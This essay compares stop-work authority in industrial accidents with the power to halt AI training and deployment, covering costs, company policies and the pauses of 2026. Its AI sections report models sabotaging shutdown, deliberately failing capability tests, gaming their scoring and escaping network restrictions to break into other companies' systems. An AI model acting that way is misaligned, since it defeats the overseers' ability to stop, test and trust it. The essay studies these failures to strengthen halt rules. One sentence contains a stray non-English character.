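Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and employed most of its crew, told everyone aboard that they could stop work by calling a "time out for safety". On 20 April 2010, while finishing a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, the crew tested whether the cement at the bottom would keep oil and gas out.

In this test, the crew lowers the pressure inside the well and monitors it. If the cement holds, the pressure stays at zero. The pressure on the drill pipe kept climbing, to about 1,400 pounds per square inch. A crew member attributed this to a "bladder effect" in the fluid above, an explanation experts later rejected. One of BP's supervisors was uneasy and asked for a second test, on a different pipe into the same well. Nothing flowed from that pipe, so the supervisors accepted the result, although the drill pipe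 still showed 1,400.

At about 8 p.m. the crew began replacing the heavy drilling fluid that had been holding back the oil and gas with lighter seawater. Pressure readings showed further signs of trouble from about 9 p.m., but several jobs were under way at once, which made the flow from the well hard to track. Gas reached the rig and exploded shortly before 10 p.m., killing eleven workers.

The people running the test could see the key reading. According to the national commission on the spill, neither the industry nor the government had a standard procedure for running or interpreting the test. A rule that any unexplained pressure meant failure would have made the bladder effect irrelevant. Without that rule, someone who wanted to stop would have had to win a technical argument against more experienced colleagues at the end of a late and expensive job.

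Fear may also have played a part. Some weeks before the accident, the inspection company Lloyd's Register interviewed workers on the rig on Transocean's behalf. The *New York Times* later reported that only about half felt they could report a risky situation without reprisal. But nothing suggests that the people who misread the test privately thought it had failed.

The crew also hesitated over the last available stop. After the explosions, a supervisor went to the panel that could seal the well and release the rig from it. The captain told him to calm down and said they were not disconnecting. By the time another manager gave permission, the supervisor had already pressed the button, but the damaged equipment did not respond. It was unclear whether the captain or the manager was in charge. The later federal rule addresses this kind of confusion by requiring that everyone on a rig know who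 has ultimate authority.

### Richmond: about forty people stood beside the leak

The best evidence about people who had doubts and did not stop work comes from Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. At about 3:50 p.m. on 6 August 2012, an operator found oil leaking from an overhead pipe at roughly 40 drips a minute. The oil was at about 640°F, close to the temperature at which it ignites without a spark. Workers could not isolate the pipe, so the only sure way to stop the leak was to shut down the whole crude oil unit, which would take hours.

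About forty people came to the scene before the accident. Inspectors told them that corrosion was thinning the pipe but that it would last until 2016, based on recent measurements. The group therefore suspected local damage, perhaps from a support rubbing against the metal. In fact, a 52-inch section of the pipe that was low in silicon had corroded faster than the parts the inspectors had measured. The group chose to strip off the insulation and find the hole before deciding whether to shut down.

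Each step gave the group at the Chevron refinery another reason to stop. When they tried to pull the insulation off with a long pole, the pipe moved. They built a scaffold, and firefighters who climbed it saw vapour coming from under the metal cover. The insulation then caught fire a few feet from the firefighters, who climbed down while colleagues put the fire out with hoses. The group next had the insulation blasted with fire hoses. Managers ordered a shutdown only when oil began to spray from the pipe. A cloud of hot vapour engulfed 19 people, all of whom escaped before or during the fire that followed. More than 15,000 residents sought medical attention, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Board Approves Chevron Refinery Final Report with a Unanimous Vote* (2015).

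Chevron's policy gave any individual the authority and responsibility to stop unsafe work. Some people present recommended a shutdown to the managers but did not use that authority. One employee told investigators that he gave his opinion and then walked away, because the decision belonged to the head operator. Another suggested stopping to rethink the job, and a manager replied that this was an emergency. Everyone else seemed to agree with the manager, and the employee did not want to "take any flack for stopping the job myself".

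Workers at the refinery did stop smaller jobs, for instance when someone skipped a step or lacked the right protective equipment. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that they had much more trouble stopping work when doing so might lead to a shutdown. Anyone could have halted the insulation work with little disruption, but the group would then have had to decide whether to close the unit. In April 2010, the refinery had also kept another unit running for two days with a leaking pipe, despite objections from operators, until the leak grew worse.

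Chevron had evidence of the hesitation. In a 2008 survey, 95 percent of operators and mechanics said they would like to be able to stop anyone's unsafe work at any time, but only 68 percent said they did so. The share who thought stopping work could get a person into trouble rose from 7 percent in 2008 to 12 percent in 2010. Managers and engineers also seemed to become less willing, as the share who would stop anyone fell from 77 to 64 percent. The board calls that fall statistically significant, but only 47 managers and engineers answered in 2008, and an ordinary comparison of the two samples gives about a one in nine chance of seeing a gap that large if willingness had not changed.

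After the board's final report on the accident, B. K. White, president of the union local at the refinery, told East Bay Express that managers still tried to talk workers out of stopping or overrode them (*Chevron Management Failures Led to Massive August 2012 Explosion in Richmond*). The union was negotiating a contract at the time, so it had an interest in making the point. California later wrote the power to shut down a refinery unit into its rules.

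### Does authority move to the person who knows most?

The researchers who studied the carriers, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, also studied air traffic control and a nuclear plant. Their work became known as high-reliability theory, and its most relevant finding is that authority shifts with conditions. On an ordinary day, people follow the hierarchy. When the pace rises, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. In a recognised emergency, people take up roles they have rehearsed. They go back to following the hierarchy once the pressure eases.

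Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe turned this into advice for managers in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). They call the shift "deference to expertise" and list four habits that should accompany it: paying close attention to small failures, resisting simple explanations, watching the actual work, and preparing to recover from surprises.

Challenger fits the theory well, because Thiokol's decision moved away from the people who knew most. Richmond fits less well. The group listened to its apparent experts, the inspectors, and at least one worker kept quiet because he thought the head operator knew better. Deferring to expertise made a stop less likely, since nobody present knew about the thin length of pipe. Weick and Sutcliffe could reply that the group accepted too simple an explanation. But the theory is better at explaining failures than predicting them if investigators can always find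 one of the five habits missing after an accident.

Charles Perrow raised a more fundamental objection in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some technologies are bound to have serious accidents, however well people run them, because their parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and are tightly coupled, meaning there is little slack to keep one failure from quickly causing the next. Handling unforeseen interactions requires people on the spot to use their own judgement, but tight coupling leaves no time to improvise, so it requires central control and drilled responses. Perrow thought an organisation could not do both at once.

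The carrier studies suggest a partial answer, since crews switched between the two ways of working as conditions changed. However, Nancy Leveson and colleagues argued in 2009 that the organisations in these studies were less tightly coupled than the theory requires. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft well apart so that they have time to correct a mistake. A flight deck crew can also send a landing aircraft round again. The low accident rates may therefore result as much from this slack as from how people share authority.

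Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He expected the history to support the optimists but found a long series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm at Volk Field in Wisconsin, and pilots there ran to nuclear-armed fighters. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights and stopped them before take-off.

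Sagan took such episodes to show that extra safety devices can create new dangers, and that organisations hide mistakes to avoid blame and so learn less than they should. La Porte and Rochlin replied in 1994 that they had never claimed good organisation could prevent every accident. They wanted to know why some organisations did so much better than Perrow's theory suggested. The episode at Volk Field supports both sides, because the safeguards caused the danger and a person on the spot ended it. The two theories lead to similar advice for designing a stop rule, which is to give people on the spot the power to act and enough slack to use it.

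### Why accidents give a distorted picture

Accident investigations can understate how often workers use stop-work authority, because they examine cases where nobody stopped in time. Suppose workers meet a serious danger 1,000 times. They stop 900 times and continue the other 100, and five of those 100 end in an accident. Investigators will examine the five, find that nobody stopped, and may conclude that the authority is useless, although workers used it nine times out of ten.

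Successful stops leave little evidence. A crew that hands back a job may record only that it needed another tool, and nobody can be sure afterwards that an accident would have happened. The go-around figures are unusually valuable because many airlines collect data from routine flights, so they can count the unstable approaches that ended in a normal landing. These figures show that the low rate of stopping is real, at least for this rule.

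An AI laboratory could build the same kind of record from the start by logging every alarm during a training run, who saw it and whether the run continued. The laboratory would learn little from counting only halts, because a year with few halts could mean either that its runs were safe or that its engineers had stopped halting unsafe ones.

### When are people more likely to stop?

Clear triggers help when people believe in them, but precision alone is not enough. The unstable approach rule gives pilots exact numbers, and they still land when an approach falls outside them. Havinga and colleagues found something similar with checklists. All but one of the crews said that at least one checklist that day contained an item they thought impossible to meet, and they carried on because any replacement crew would have faced the same obstacle. The researchers linked only one stop to a checklist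 requirement. The crew was working beside a railway and needed a rail observer, which the dispatchers could arrange.

Shutdown criteria set in advance would have spared individuals at Richmond from having to argue. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that stop-work authority is a weak safeguard because people have to use it while a problem is unfolding, often against a supervisor's instructions. It had reached the same view after a 1999 fire at the Tosco refinery in nearby Martinez killed four workers, whose managers said the workers should have stopped the job. The board preferred preset criteria because staff then only have to decide whether a leak meets them. Chevron has since adopted a leak procedure that would require a shutdown in the circumstances that arose at Richmond. Writers in the Journal of Petroleum Technology likewise call stop work a last resort and suggest checking more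 carefully whether a job is safe to start.

Blajev and Curtis think automatic warnings of an unstable approach could be the most effective improvement, partly because a junior pilot finds it easier to repeat a fact than to question the captain's judgement. They also favour mandatory calls on every approach. If pilots speak only when something is wrong, silence can mean that all is well or that someone is afraid to speak up.

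The evidence for drills is weaker. Carrier crews rehearse constantly, but they do many other things that could explain their record. Pilots rarely fly go-arounds, and Blajev and Curtis recommend more realistic training. Yet the pilots who landed felt as confident about flying a go-around as those who flew one. Practice may do more to make stopping safe than to make people choose to stop. Havinga and colleagues note that assertiveness training has made aircrew more willing to challenge superiors in exercises, but that researchers have not found that the wider training programmes reduce accidents.

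Managers influence whether people use the authority mainly by how they respond after a stop. One operator at the water utility dismissed the slogan "zero harm" but said that "stopping when you don't feel safe is actually how we do things". Colleagues had stopped because they were tired, and nobody had punished them. Airline managers seemed less interested in go-arounds. Only 164 of the 880 visitors to a survey for them completed it, which the researchers took as a sign of disengagement, though busy managers ignore many surveys. Blajev and Curtis want airlines to set targets for compliance and to follow up every landing from an unstable approach without punishing the crew.

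Making it easy for people to stop takes more than protecting them from dismissal. Managers at Watts Bar discouraged operators without having to sack them, and the pilots who landed felt a little more pressure from their peers even though their companies would have backed them. The water crews found stopping easiest because it did not make them stand out, they did not have to justify it, and someone else could usually finish the job.

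## What does halting a training run stop, and what does it cost?

Halting a training run stops the software from changing the model's parameters. It doesn't delete the saved model or undo anything the model has already done outside the data centre. A halt usually causes little disruption, because large runs already stop several times a day when hardware fails, and engineers have become good at restarting them.

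### What happens when a run stops?

Most large runs are synchronous, so every GPU (the chip that does most of the computing) must finish its share of a step before any can start the next. On about 100,000 GPUs, a step takes roughly 20 seconds. A run that stops suddenly loses all the work since the last checkpoint, including the unfinished step. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) gives 30 minutes or 100 steps as common gaps between checkpoints. With a 30-minute gap, a sudden stop loses 15 minutes of work on average. An engineer who halts a run on purpose can avoid most of this loss by saving a checkpoint first, if it is safe to let the run continue that long.

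To restart the run, the system finds working machines, starts the training software, loads the checkpoint (often terabytes of data) and repeats the lost work. At ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, restarting often took more than 10 minutes on 10,000 GPUs. Some of the delay grows with the number of GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta needed 17 seconds to reconnect 16,000 GPUs to each other but about 200 seconds for 98,000.

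### How often do runs already stop?

Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. Over 54 days, the run stopped 419 times unexpectedly and 47 times for planned work, or about once every 2.8 hours, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The machines still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times, and software handled the other interruptions.

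Larger runs fail more often. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, with up to 10 minutes to recover each time. A 10-minute recovery would leave 8 of every 18 minutes for training, or 44 percent. They call the 18 minutes an estimate in one place and production data in another, so it is probably a rough figure. They divided the GPUs into groups, each with a full copy of the model, so that the others could continue while a failed group restarted. This cut the delay to 3 minutes and raised the share of time spent training to 80 percent. *FailBench* (2026), which proposes a common test for such methods, calls failure at this scale "routine rather than exceptional".

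Engineers also stop runs on purpose. ByteDance's staff did so 9,582 times in three months, mainly to change code or data. These stops made up about 17 percent of the interruptions that Wan and colleagues counted. With the company's newer system, a run resumes about a minute after such a change. A three-month run on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97 percent of its time on useful work despite its stops.

A ten-minute halt is therefore not unusual for the people who run these machines. A halt for safety would probably last longer, because someone has to find out what went wrong. The most similar hardware problem is silent data corruption, in which a chip produces wrong numbers without an error message. On a run with about 32,000 GPUs, Meta's engineers traced 37 interruptions caused by bad numbers to seven faulty machines, and the investigations took several hours to several days. An engineer who sees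 a model behaving strangely has a similar problem, because neither an error message nor a restart would explain the behaviour.

The methods that keep runs going could also interfere with a halt. Software that restarts crashed runs might restart a halted one unless the halt command disables that software. Cutting the power to one building might not stop a run that uses Meta's design, which puts the groups in different data centres and lets the rest continue when one drops out. Engineers with halt authority would need a command that reaches every group and prevents an automatic restart.

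### Is halted pre-training in a safe state?

Perez's four types of stop (escalator, process plant, railway and AI agent) help show how much a halt achieves at each stage of an AI model's life.

Halting pre-training, the text-prediction stage, is most like stopping an escalator, and it leaves the nearest thing in AI to a true safe state. The model has no tools yet, so stopping the computation endangers almost nobody. A tripped reactor needs cooling for days, but a file of parameters does nothing until someone runs it.

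Halting a training run does not stop earlier checkpoints that staff may be testing on other machines, unless the halt covers them too. Stopping tens of thousands of GPUs at once can also change a data centre's power use by tens of megawatts, which Meta found was "stretching the limits of the power grid". A crash can cause the same swing, so a large data centre has to be able to cope with it anyway.

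Pre-training is as easy to stop as an escalator, but it is harder to know when to stop it. Anyone can see that a person's clothes are caught in an escalator's steps, but recognizing a danger in the measurements from a training run takes the expertise of a plant operator.

### What if the model is using tools?

In reinforcement learning, some machines run copies of the model as it attempts tasks, and others use the scores from those attempts to adjust its parameters. Engineers can restart the two groups separately. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) describes a test on 128 GPUs with a deliberate fault every ten training steps. Restarts took about 20 percent of the total time with ByteDance's system, which restarts both groups after a fault, and less than 5 percent with a system that handles them separately.

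The faster design saves money, but copies of the model could keep acting after the learning has stopped, so a halt has to stop both the learning and the copies. The model's attempts at tasks also take longer when it uses software tools, so more of them are likely to be half finished when the halt comes.

This kind of halt resembles shutting down a process plant, where operators must take steps in the right order. Perez points out that a model only produces output, such as a request to send an email, which an ordinary program then carries out. Staff can therefore stop the actions by revoking the program's passwords, closing its accounts or cutting its network connection, whatever the model produces. A sensible order would be to cut outside access, stop the copies of the model, cancel any tasks they have scheduled, and save the records before clearing the machines. If staff only stopped the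 copies, a task that a copy had scheduled for midnight could still run.

A halt cannot undo what the model has already done. If it has copied a file to an outside server or broken into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, someone has to find the damage and repair it. A halted run is safe only if the model had no outside access or staff have accounted for everything it did with that access.

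The model may also resist, which puts this halt partly in Perez's fourth type. He cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues with thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Most models were more likely to resist when that instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions meant to outrank a user's requests. These situations were artificial, and Perez notes that models often suspect a test. In a separate benchmark built from ordinary scenarios, models resisted about 16 percent of the time. The experiments show that resistance is possible, but nobody knows how common it would be in a real training run.

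Reinforcement learning could also teach a model to resist being halted. Orseau and Armstrong showed in 2016 that a repeatedly interrupted system may learn to avoid or seek interruptions, depending on how they affect its score. Some training methods do not have this problem. Halting the whole run should carry less risk than interrupting single attempts, as long as engineers discard the unfinished attempts instead of scoring them.

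Relying on the model's cooperation would be unwise in either case. The model should not be able to change the halt controls, which is difficult to ensure if it写 much of the laboratory's software. Process plants have had a similar problem. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software designed to reprogram the plant's safety shutdown controllers. They found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

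### What if customers depend on the model?

Withdrawing a deployed model is more like stopping a train, because other people have arranged their work around it. Perez imagines an AI agent that controls a country's energy supply and diverts power from the plants that make the country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, which take days to recover. Withdrawing a model might also cause trouble for a hospital or power company where it had never malfunctioned.

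Railways deal with this by choosing where a train stops. On current British carriages, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations, the train keeps moving while the driver decides whether to stop or continue to a platform where people can get off. When the US government grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, it similarly let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing.

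An AI company could let its customers' agents finish a task or hand it to a person before the model goes offline. This suits a fault that does harm slowly. It would be a bad way to stop an agent that was attacking someone, because it might let the agent finish the attack.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest preparing for these cases before a model is released. In one of their scenarios, a company limits how often customers can use a model after people misuse it, but exempts pre-approved emergency services and energy companies and discusses alternatives with other safety-critical customers. They also recommend contracts that let the company restrict a model, so that customers know this may happen. Limiting a model is sometimes enough. When the US regulator recalled about two million Tesla cars over their Autosteer feature in 2023, the cars stayed on the road and received a software update that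 added warnings and restrictions.

If the deployed model is an agent, it also belongs to Perez's fourth type. The developer, the customer and the cloud company can each stop part of what it does, but possibly none of them can stop all of it.

### Can a halted model start again?

A system can be safe when it stops and dangerous a few hours later. In July 2013 a crew parked a freight train full of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. The engineer had set too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it off, following the railway's instructions. The air pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town, where 47 people died. The Canadian government then issued rules on securing parked trains, including measures to keep unauthorised people out of the cab.

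A halted model stays off until someone runs it, which anyone who can read the checkpoint and has enough computers can do. That could be a thief, or another team in the laboratory that doesn't know why the run stopped. The parameters are also easy to copy, so after a halt the laboratory would need to find every copy, restrict access to the checkpoints and record who may lift the restriction. Deleting the checkpoints would prevent anyone from running them, but it would also destroy evidence and make a mistaken halt very expensive.

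### What does an idle hour cost?

The prices in the following example are round numbers for illustration. Suppose that a laboratory rents 100,000 accelerators, a general name for GPUs and similar chips, at $2.50 each per hour. An idle hour costs

100,000 × $2.50 = $250,000,

and an idle day costs $6 million. A reactor that produces 1,000 megawatts and sells its electricity for $50 per megawatt-hour loses

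1,000 × 24 × $50 = $1.2 million

a day. On these assumptions, halting the training run costs five times as much per day as shutting down the reactor. But the reactor may be off for several days after a scram, while the run could resume within minutes if the alarm proved false. The shortest sudden halt, with 15 minutes of lost work and 10 minutes to restart, would cost about $104,000.

The idle-hour figure could be too high, because the laboratory can use the chips for other work during the halt. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved resources to safety work when it paused some of its training in August 2026. The figure could also be far too low if the problem began well before the halt. If a dangerous behaviour had developed over a week, the latest checkpoint would contain it, and engineers might have to return to a checkpoint from before it began.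 Repeating that week of training would cost $42 million.

Halting all of a company's training would cost much more. In early 2026 OpenAI expected to spend nearly $440 billion on training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. If that money covers the five years from 2026 to 2030 and the company spends it evenly, training costs about $240 million a day, 40 times as much as in the example. The true figure may be higher, since the company's forecast for all its computing later rose from about $600 billion to $856 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

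Monitoring for danger may cost more than halting a run. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI's new safety monitoring increases its use of computing power by about 20 percent. If that applied to the whole run in the example, monitoring would cost $1.2 million a day, as much as halting the run for almost five hours every day. A laboratory that pays for such monitoring can also afford to halt the run when the monitoring finds a problem.

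### When is a halt worth its cost?

Suppose that an engineer sees a warning sign. Let *p* be the probability that the run will cause harm if it continues, *L* the size of the loss, and *C* the cost of a halt. Continuing has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Halting costs *C* and, for the moment, let us assume that it always prevents the harm. The halt is therefore worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ *L*.

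For a one-hour halt and a possible loss of $1 billion, the threshold is $250,000 ÷ $1 billion, or 0.025 percent (1 in 4,000). The table shows how the threshold changes with the length of the halt and the size of the loss.

| Length of halt | Cost of idle accelerators | Threshold for a $1 billion loss | Threshold for a $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $250,000 | 0.025% | 0.00025% |
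| 1 day | $6 million | 0.6% | 0.006% |
| 1 week | $42 million | 4.2% | 0.042% |
| 2 weeks | $84 million | 8.4% | 0.084% |

A short halt needs very little evidence to justify it, but a long one needs much more. Engineers can use the cheap first hour to look for evidence and then decide whether to continue the halt. Stopping no more than necessary also saves money. Halting all of OpenAI's training for a day, at the rough cost above, would take a 24 percent chance of a $1 billion loss to justify.

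A halt does not always work. If it has only a 50 percent chance of preventing the harm, perhaps because the model has already copied itself elsewhere, the threshold doubles. For a deployed model, *C* must also include the harm to customers who lose the service. The harm to a hospital that loses a system it needs could far exceed the cost of idle chips.

### What does the rule leave out?

The biggest thing the rule leaves out is that a halt delays a company relative to its rivals. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning with Meta's faster pace, and Constantin reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause. If each day of delay cost a company $50 million in lost business, the threshold for a one-hour halt would rise from 0.025 to about 0.23 percent. That is still low, but over a two-week pause the lost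 business would be $700 million. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies which act cautiously will fall behind those that don't. The public could be worse off if a careless company takes the lead, although a delay of a few hours is unlikely to cause that.

The decision to halt also depends on whose losses count. A company pays the full cost of a halt, but much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. If the company expected to bear only a tenth of a $1 billion loss, it would want a probability above 0.25 percent before halting for an hour, ten times the threshold for society. The governments behind a joint AI lab would have more reason to count harm to their own citizens, though perhaps not harm in countries outside the project.

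Estimating the probability is harder than the arithmetic. No reliable records show how often a given warning sign leads to harm, and an engineer cannot tell a 0.01 percent chance from a 0.1 percent chance by looking at a screen. The model may even distort the evidence. Perez cites experiments in which models deliberately failed tests of their abilities. The calculation is most useful when the answer is clear despite these problems, such as when an engineer thinks the chance of serious harm is at least 1 percent and a one-hour halt would be enough to check.

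The rule stops being useful when the possible loss is extreme. If the possible loss is $10 trillion, a one-hour halt is worth its cost whenever the probability of that loss exceeds 1 in 40 million. Nobody could rule out such a small chance on any day of training, so an engineer who followed the rule literally would never let the run continue. A laboratory would have to require some observed sign of danger, such as an attempt by the model to get around access controls, and account for false halts when setting the threshold.

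## Who can halt training or deployment at the AI companies today?

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they designate has the final say on whether a model is safe enough to release. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also leave their largest safety decisions to senior people. No known public document from any of the three companies lets an individual engineer halt a training run on their own judgement. The closest is a rule OpenAI described in August 2026, under which certain teams should pause an activity if they cannot show within half an hour that an alarm is false.

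### What do the companies' safety policies require?

Many AI companies' published policies on severe risks include conditions for halting development or deployment. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve of these policies. Eight set conditions for halting a model's development and nine set conditions for halting its deployment. Only six do both, and they belong to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi. The policies began as voluntary promises, but California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish such a policy and comply with it, so a company that ignored its own halt rule might break the law.

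OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a "High" and a "Critical" level for each of three kinds of ability: making biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

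At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or their delegate makes the decision and can do so without waiting for the group, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can reappoint them. The group is therefore much weaker than a station in a launch poll and less independent than a range safety officer.

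OpenAI's board can overrule the chief executive through its Safety and Security Committee, which became independent in 2024 under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. When Delaware's attorney general let OpenAI restructure in October 2025, the terms included the committee's power to halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. But the committee relies on company leaders to brief it about safety tests. NASA's most senior officials also relied on others to brief them before the Challenger launch, and nobody told them about the engineers' objections.

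An OpenAI engineer can report a suspected breach of the framework and ask for a summary of the test results. If the risk is urgent, the advisory group can fast-track its review while its chair works with the company's leadership on an immediate response. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to meet European rules, lists employees' warnings as one way to detect an incident and describes the response teams that contain it. Some members of these teams presumably have the access needed to shut things down, but access alone doesn't give them the right to do so.

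Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the main decisions under that version. In 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a looser third version, which the AI policy research organisation GovAI describes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now publishes reports in which it can state that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed.

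The third version does add a check when Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by its marginal risk, meaning how much its model adds to the danger that other companies' models already create. Both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it, must then approve. OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI announces the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. Under both policies, unlike reactor scram rules, the decision to stop can depend on what competitors are doing.

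Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels" for misuse, for AI that accelerates AI research and for models that act against their developers' intentions. METR lists Google DeepMind's policy among the six with conditions for halting both development and deployment. Under the policy's February 2025 version, company councils reviewed and approved the response when a model came near one of these levels.

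These policies mostly concern a model's capabilities, which staff measure in planned tests. An engineer watching a training run is more likely to see something the model has done. OpenAI's framework is also meant to prevent only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face fell far below that scale, so a halt in response to it needed some other rule or an executive's decision. In this respect the frameworks are closer to launch commit criteria than to a scram.

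### OpenAI's half-hour rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that responds to a model's behaviour. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

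One important strength of this rule is that, as with the Toyota cord, work stops if nobody resolves the problem in time. Staff therefore do not have to prove that the danger is real, as the Challenger engineers felt they had to.

OpenAI's rule still falls well short of stop-work authority. The half-hour begins with an alert from the monitoring system, so the rule doesn't cover an engineer who notices something the system has missed. OpenAI has also given the duty to three teams without publicly explaining what happens if they disagree, for example if the research team wants to continue the run and the security team wants to stop it. Each team might also wait for another to act, much as about forty people at Richmond stood near a leak and left the decision to someone else.

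If both steps take their full time, the activity could continue for an hour after the system first detects it. That may be acceptable if a model is cheating on a programming exercise, but it is a long time if the model is attacking another company. Anthropic's newer system acts sooner. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), when a model appears to be trying to escape its test environment, the system blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built a similar system for reinforcement learning, but had to modify it so that training would not reward the model for evading the system.

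OpenAI also has automatic stops. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes monitors, similar to those the company uses internally, that stop potentially unauthorised activity by the released version of Astra, its most capable model at the time. But the automatic stop failed in the September 2026 run that staff had to halt by hand. If the half-hour rule applied to that alert, staff took about five times as long as it allows, at two and a half hours.

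Regular tests of the stop might have revealed the fault. OpenAI's 2025 framework gave safety drills a lower priority and shifted attention to continuous red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. Red-teaming can show whether a model gets past a monitor, but a company also needs to check that the run ends when the monitor sends the stop command. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a stop authority is only a claim until someone has used or tested it.

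### The halts of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work in 2026. Several of these halts involved training environments, which are sets of scored tasks that a model practises on during reinforcement learning.

| When | What stopped | Reason | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview | The model was learning to game its scoring | Training resumed from an earlier checkpoint |
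| April | Anthropic froze changes to its training environments | Faulty environments were arriving faster than staff could fix them | After about a month, with a new review process |
| 12 June | Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | A US government order | Access returned in stages by 1 July |
| July | OpenAI paused research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools that reach the internet | The Hugging Face break-in | Staff reviewed each kind of work separately |
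| Announced 18 August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The break-in and Astra's possible hacking abilities | After two weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same concerns | OpenAI restarted it under new security requirements |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments | Its models had broken into real computer systems during tests | Most resumed after several weeks |

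In their posts about these pauses, neither company named the person who ordered them. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI's pause of reinforcement learning was the first time it had halted development for safety reasons. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. They were also a response to Astra, since OpenAI had announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that the model had Critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

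Anthropic's halt in February looks most like something an engineering team might do for itself. The model had started addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to add disclaimers, which raised its honesty score. Staff rolled training back three days, which removed both behaviors, and then changed the training environments so that the model would not learn them again. At the $6 million a day in the earlier example, repeating three days of training would cost $18 million, though Anthropic's actual cost may have been very different.

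The company could treat this as a fault in the training, so nobody had to argue that the model was dangerous. The water repair crews stopped jobs easily for much the same reason. So a laboratory could let engineers halt a run for any unexplained behaviour, without first having to call it a safety problem.

The August pauses received a mixed response. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the company's pause a positive sign. She described pacing development as companies giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that nothing guarantees they will. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler called the pauses a good first step but said the industry needed more than "ad hoc decisions to slow down". His criticism is fair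 even if every pause was wise, because staff cannot plan around rules executives make up after each incident.

### Two months between the first sign and the audit

OpenAI's engineers saw some of the warning signs long before the company halted anything. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, who draw on a report by a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly, engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. By then, OpenAI's agents had evaded network restrictions for months and broken into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face.

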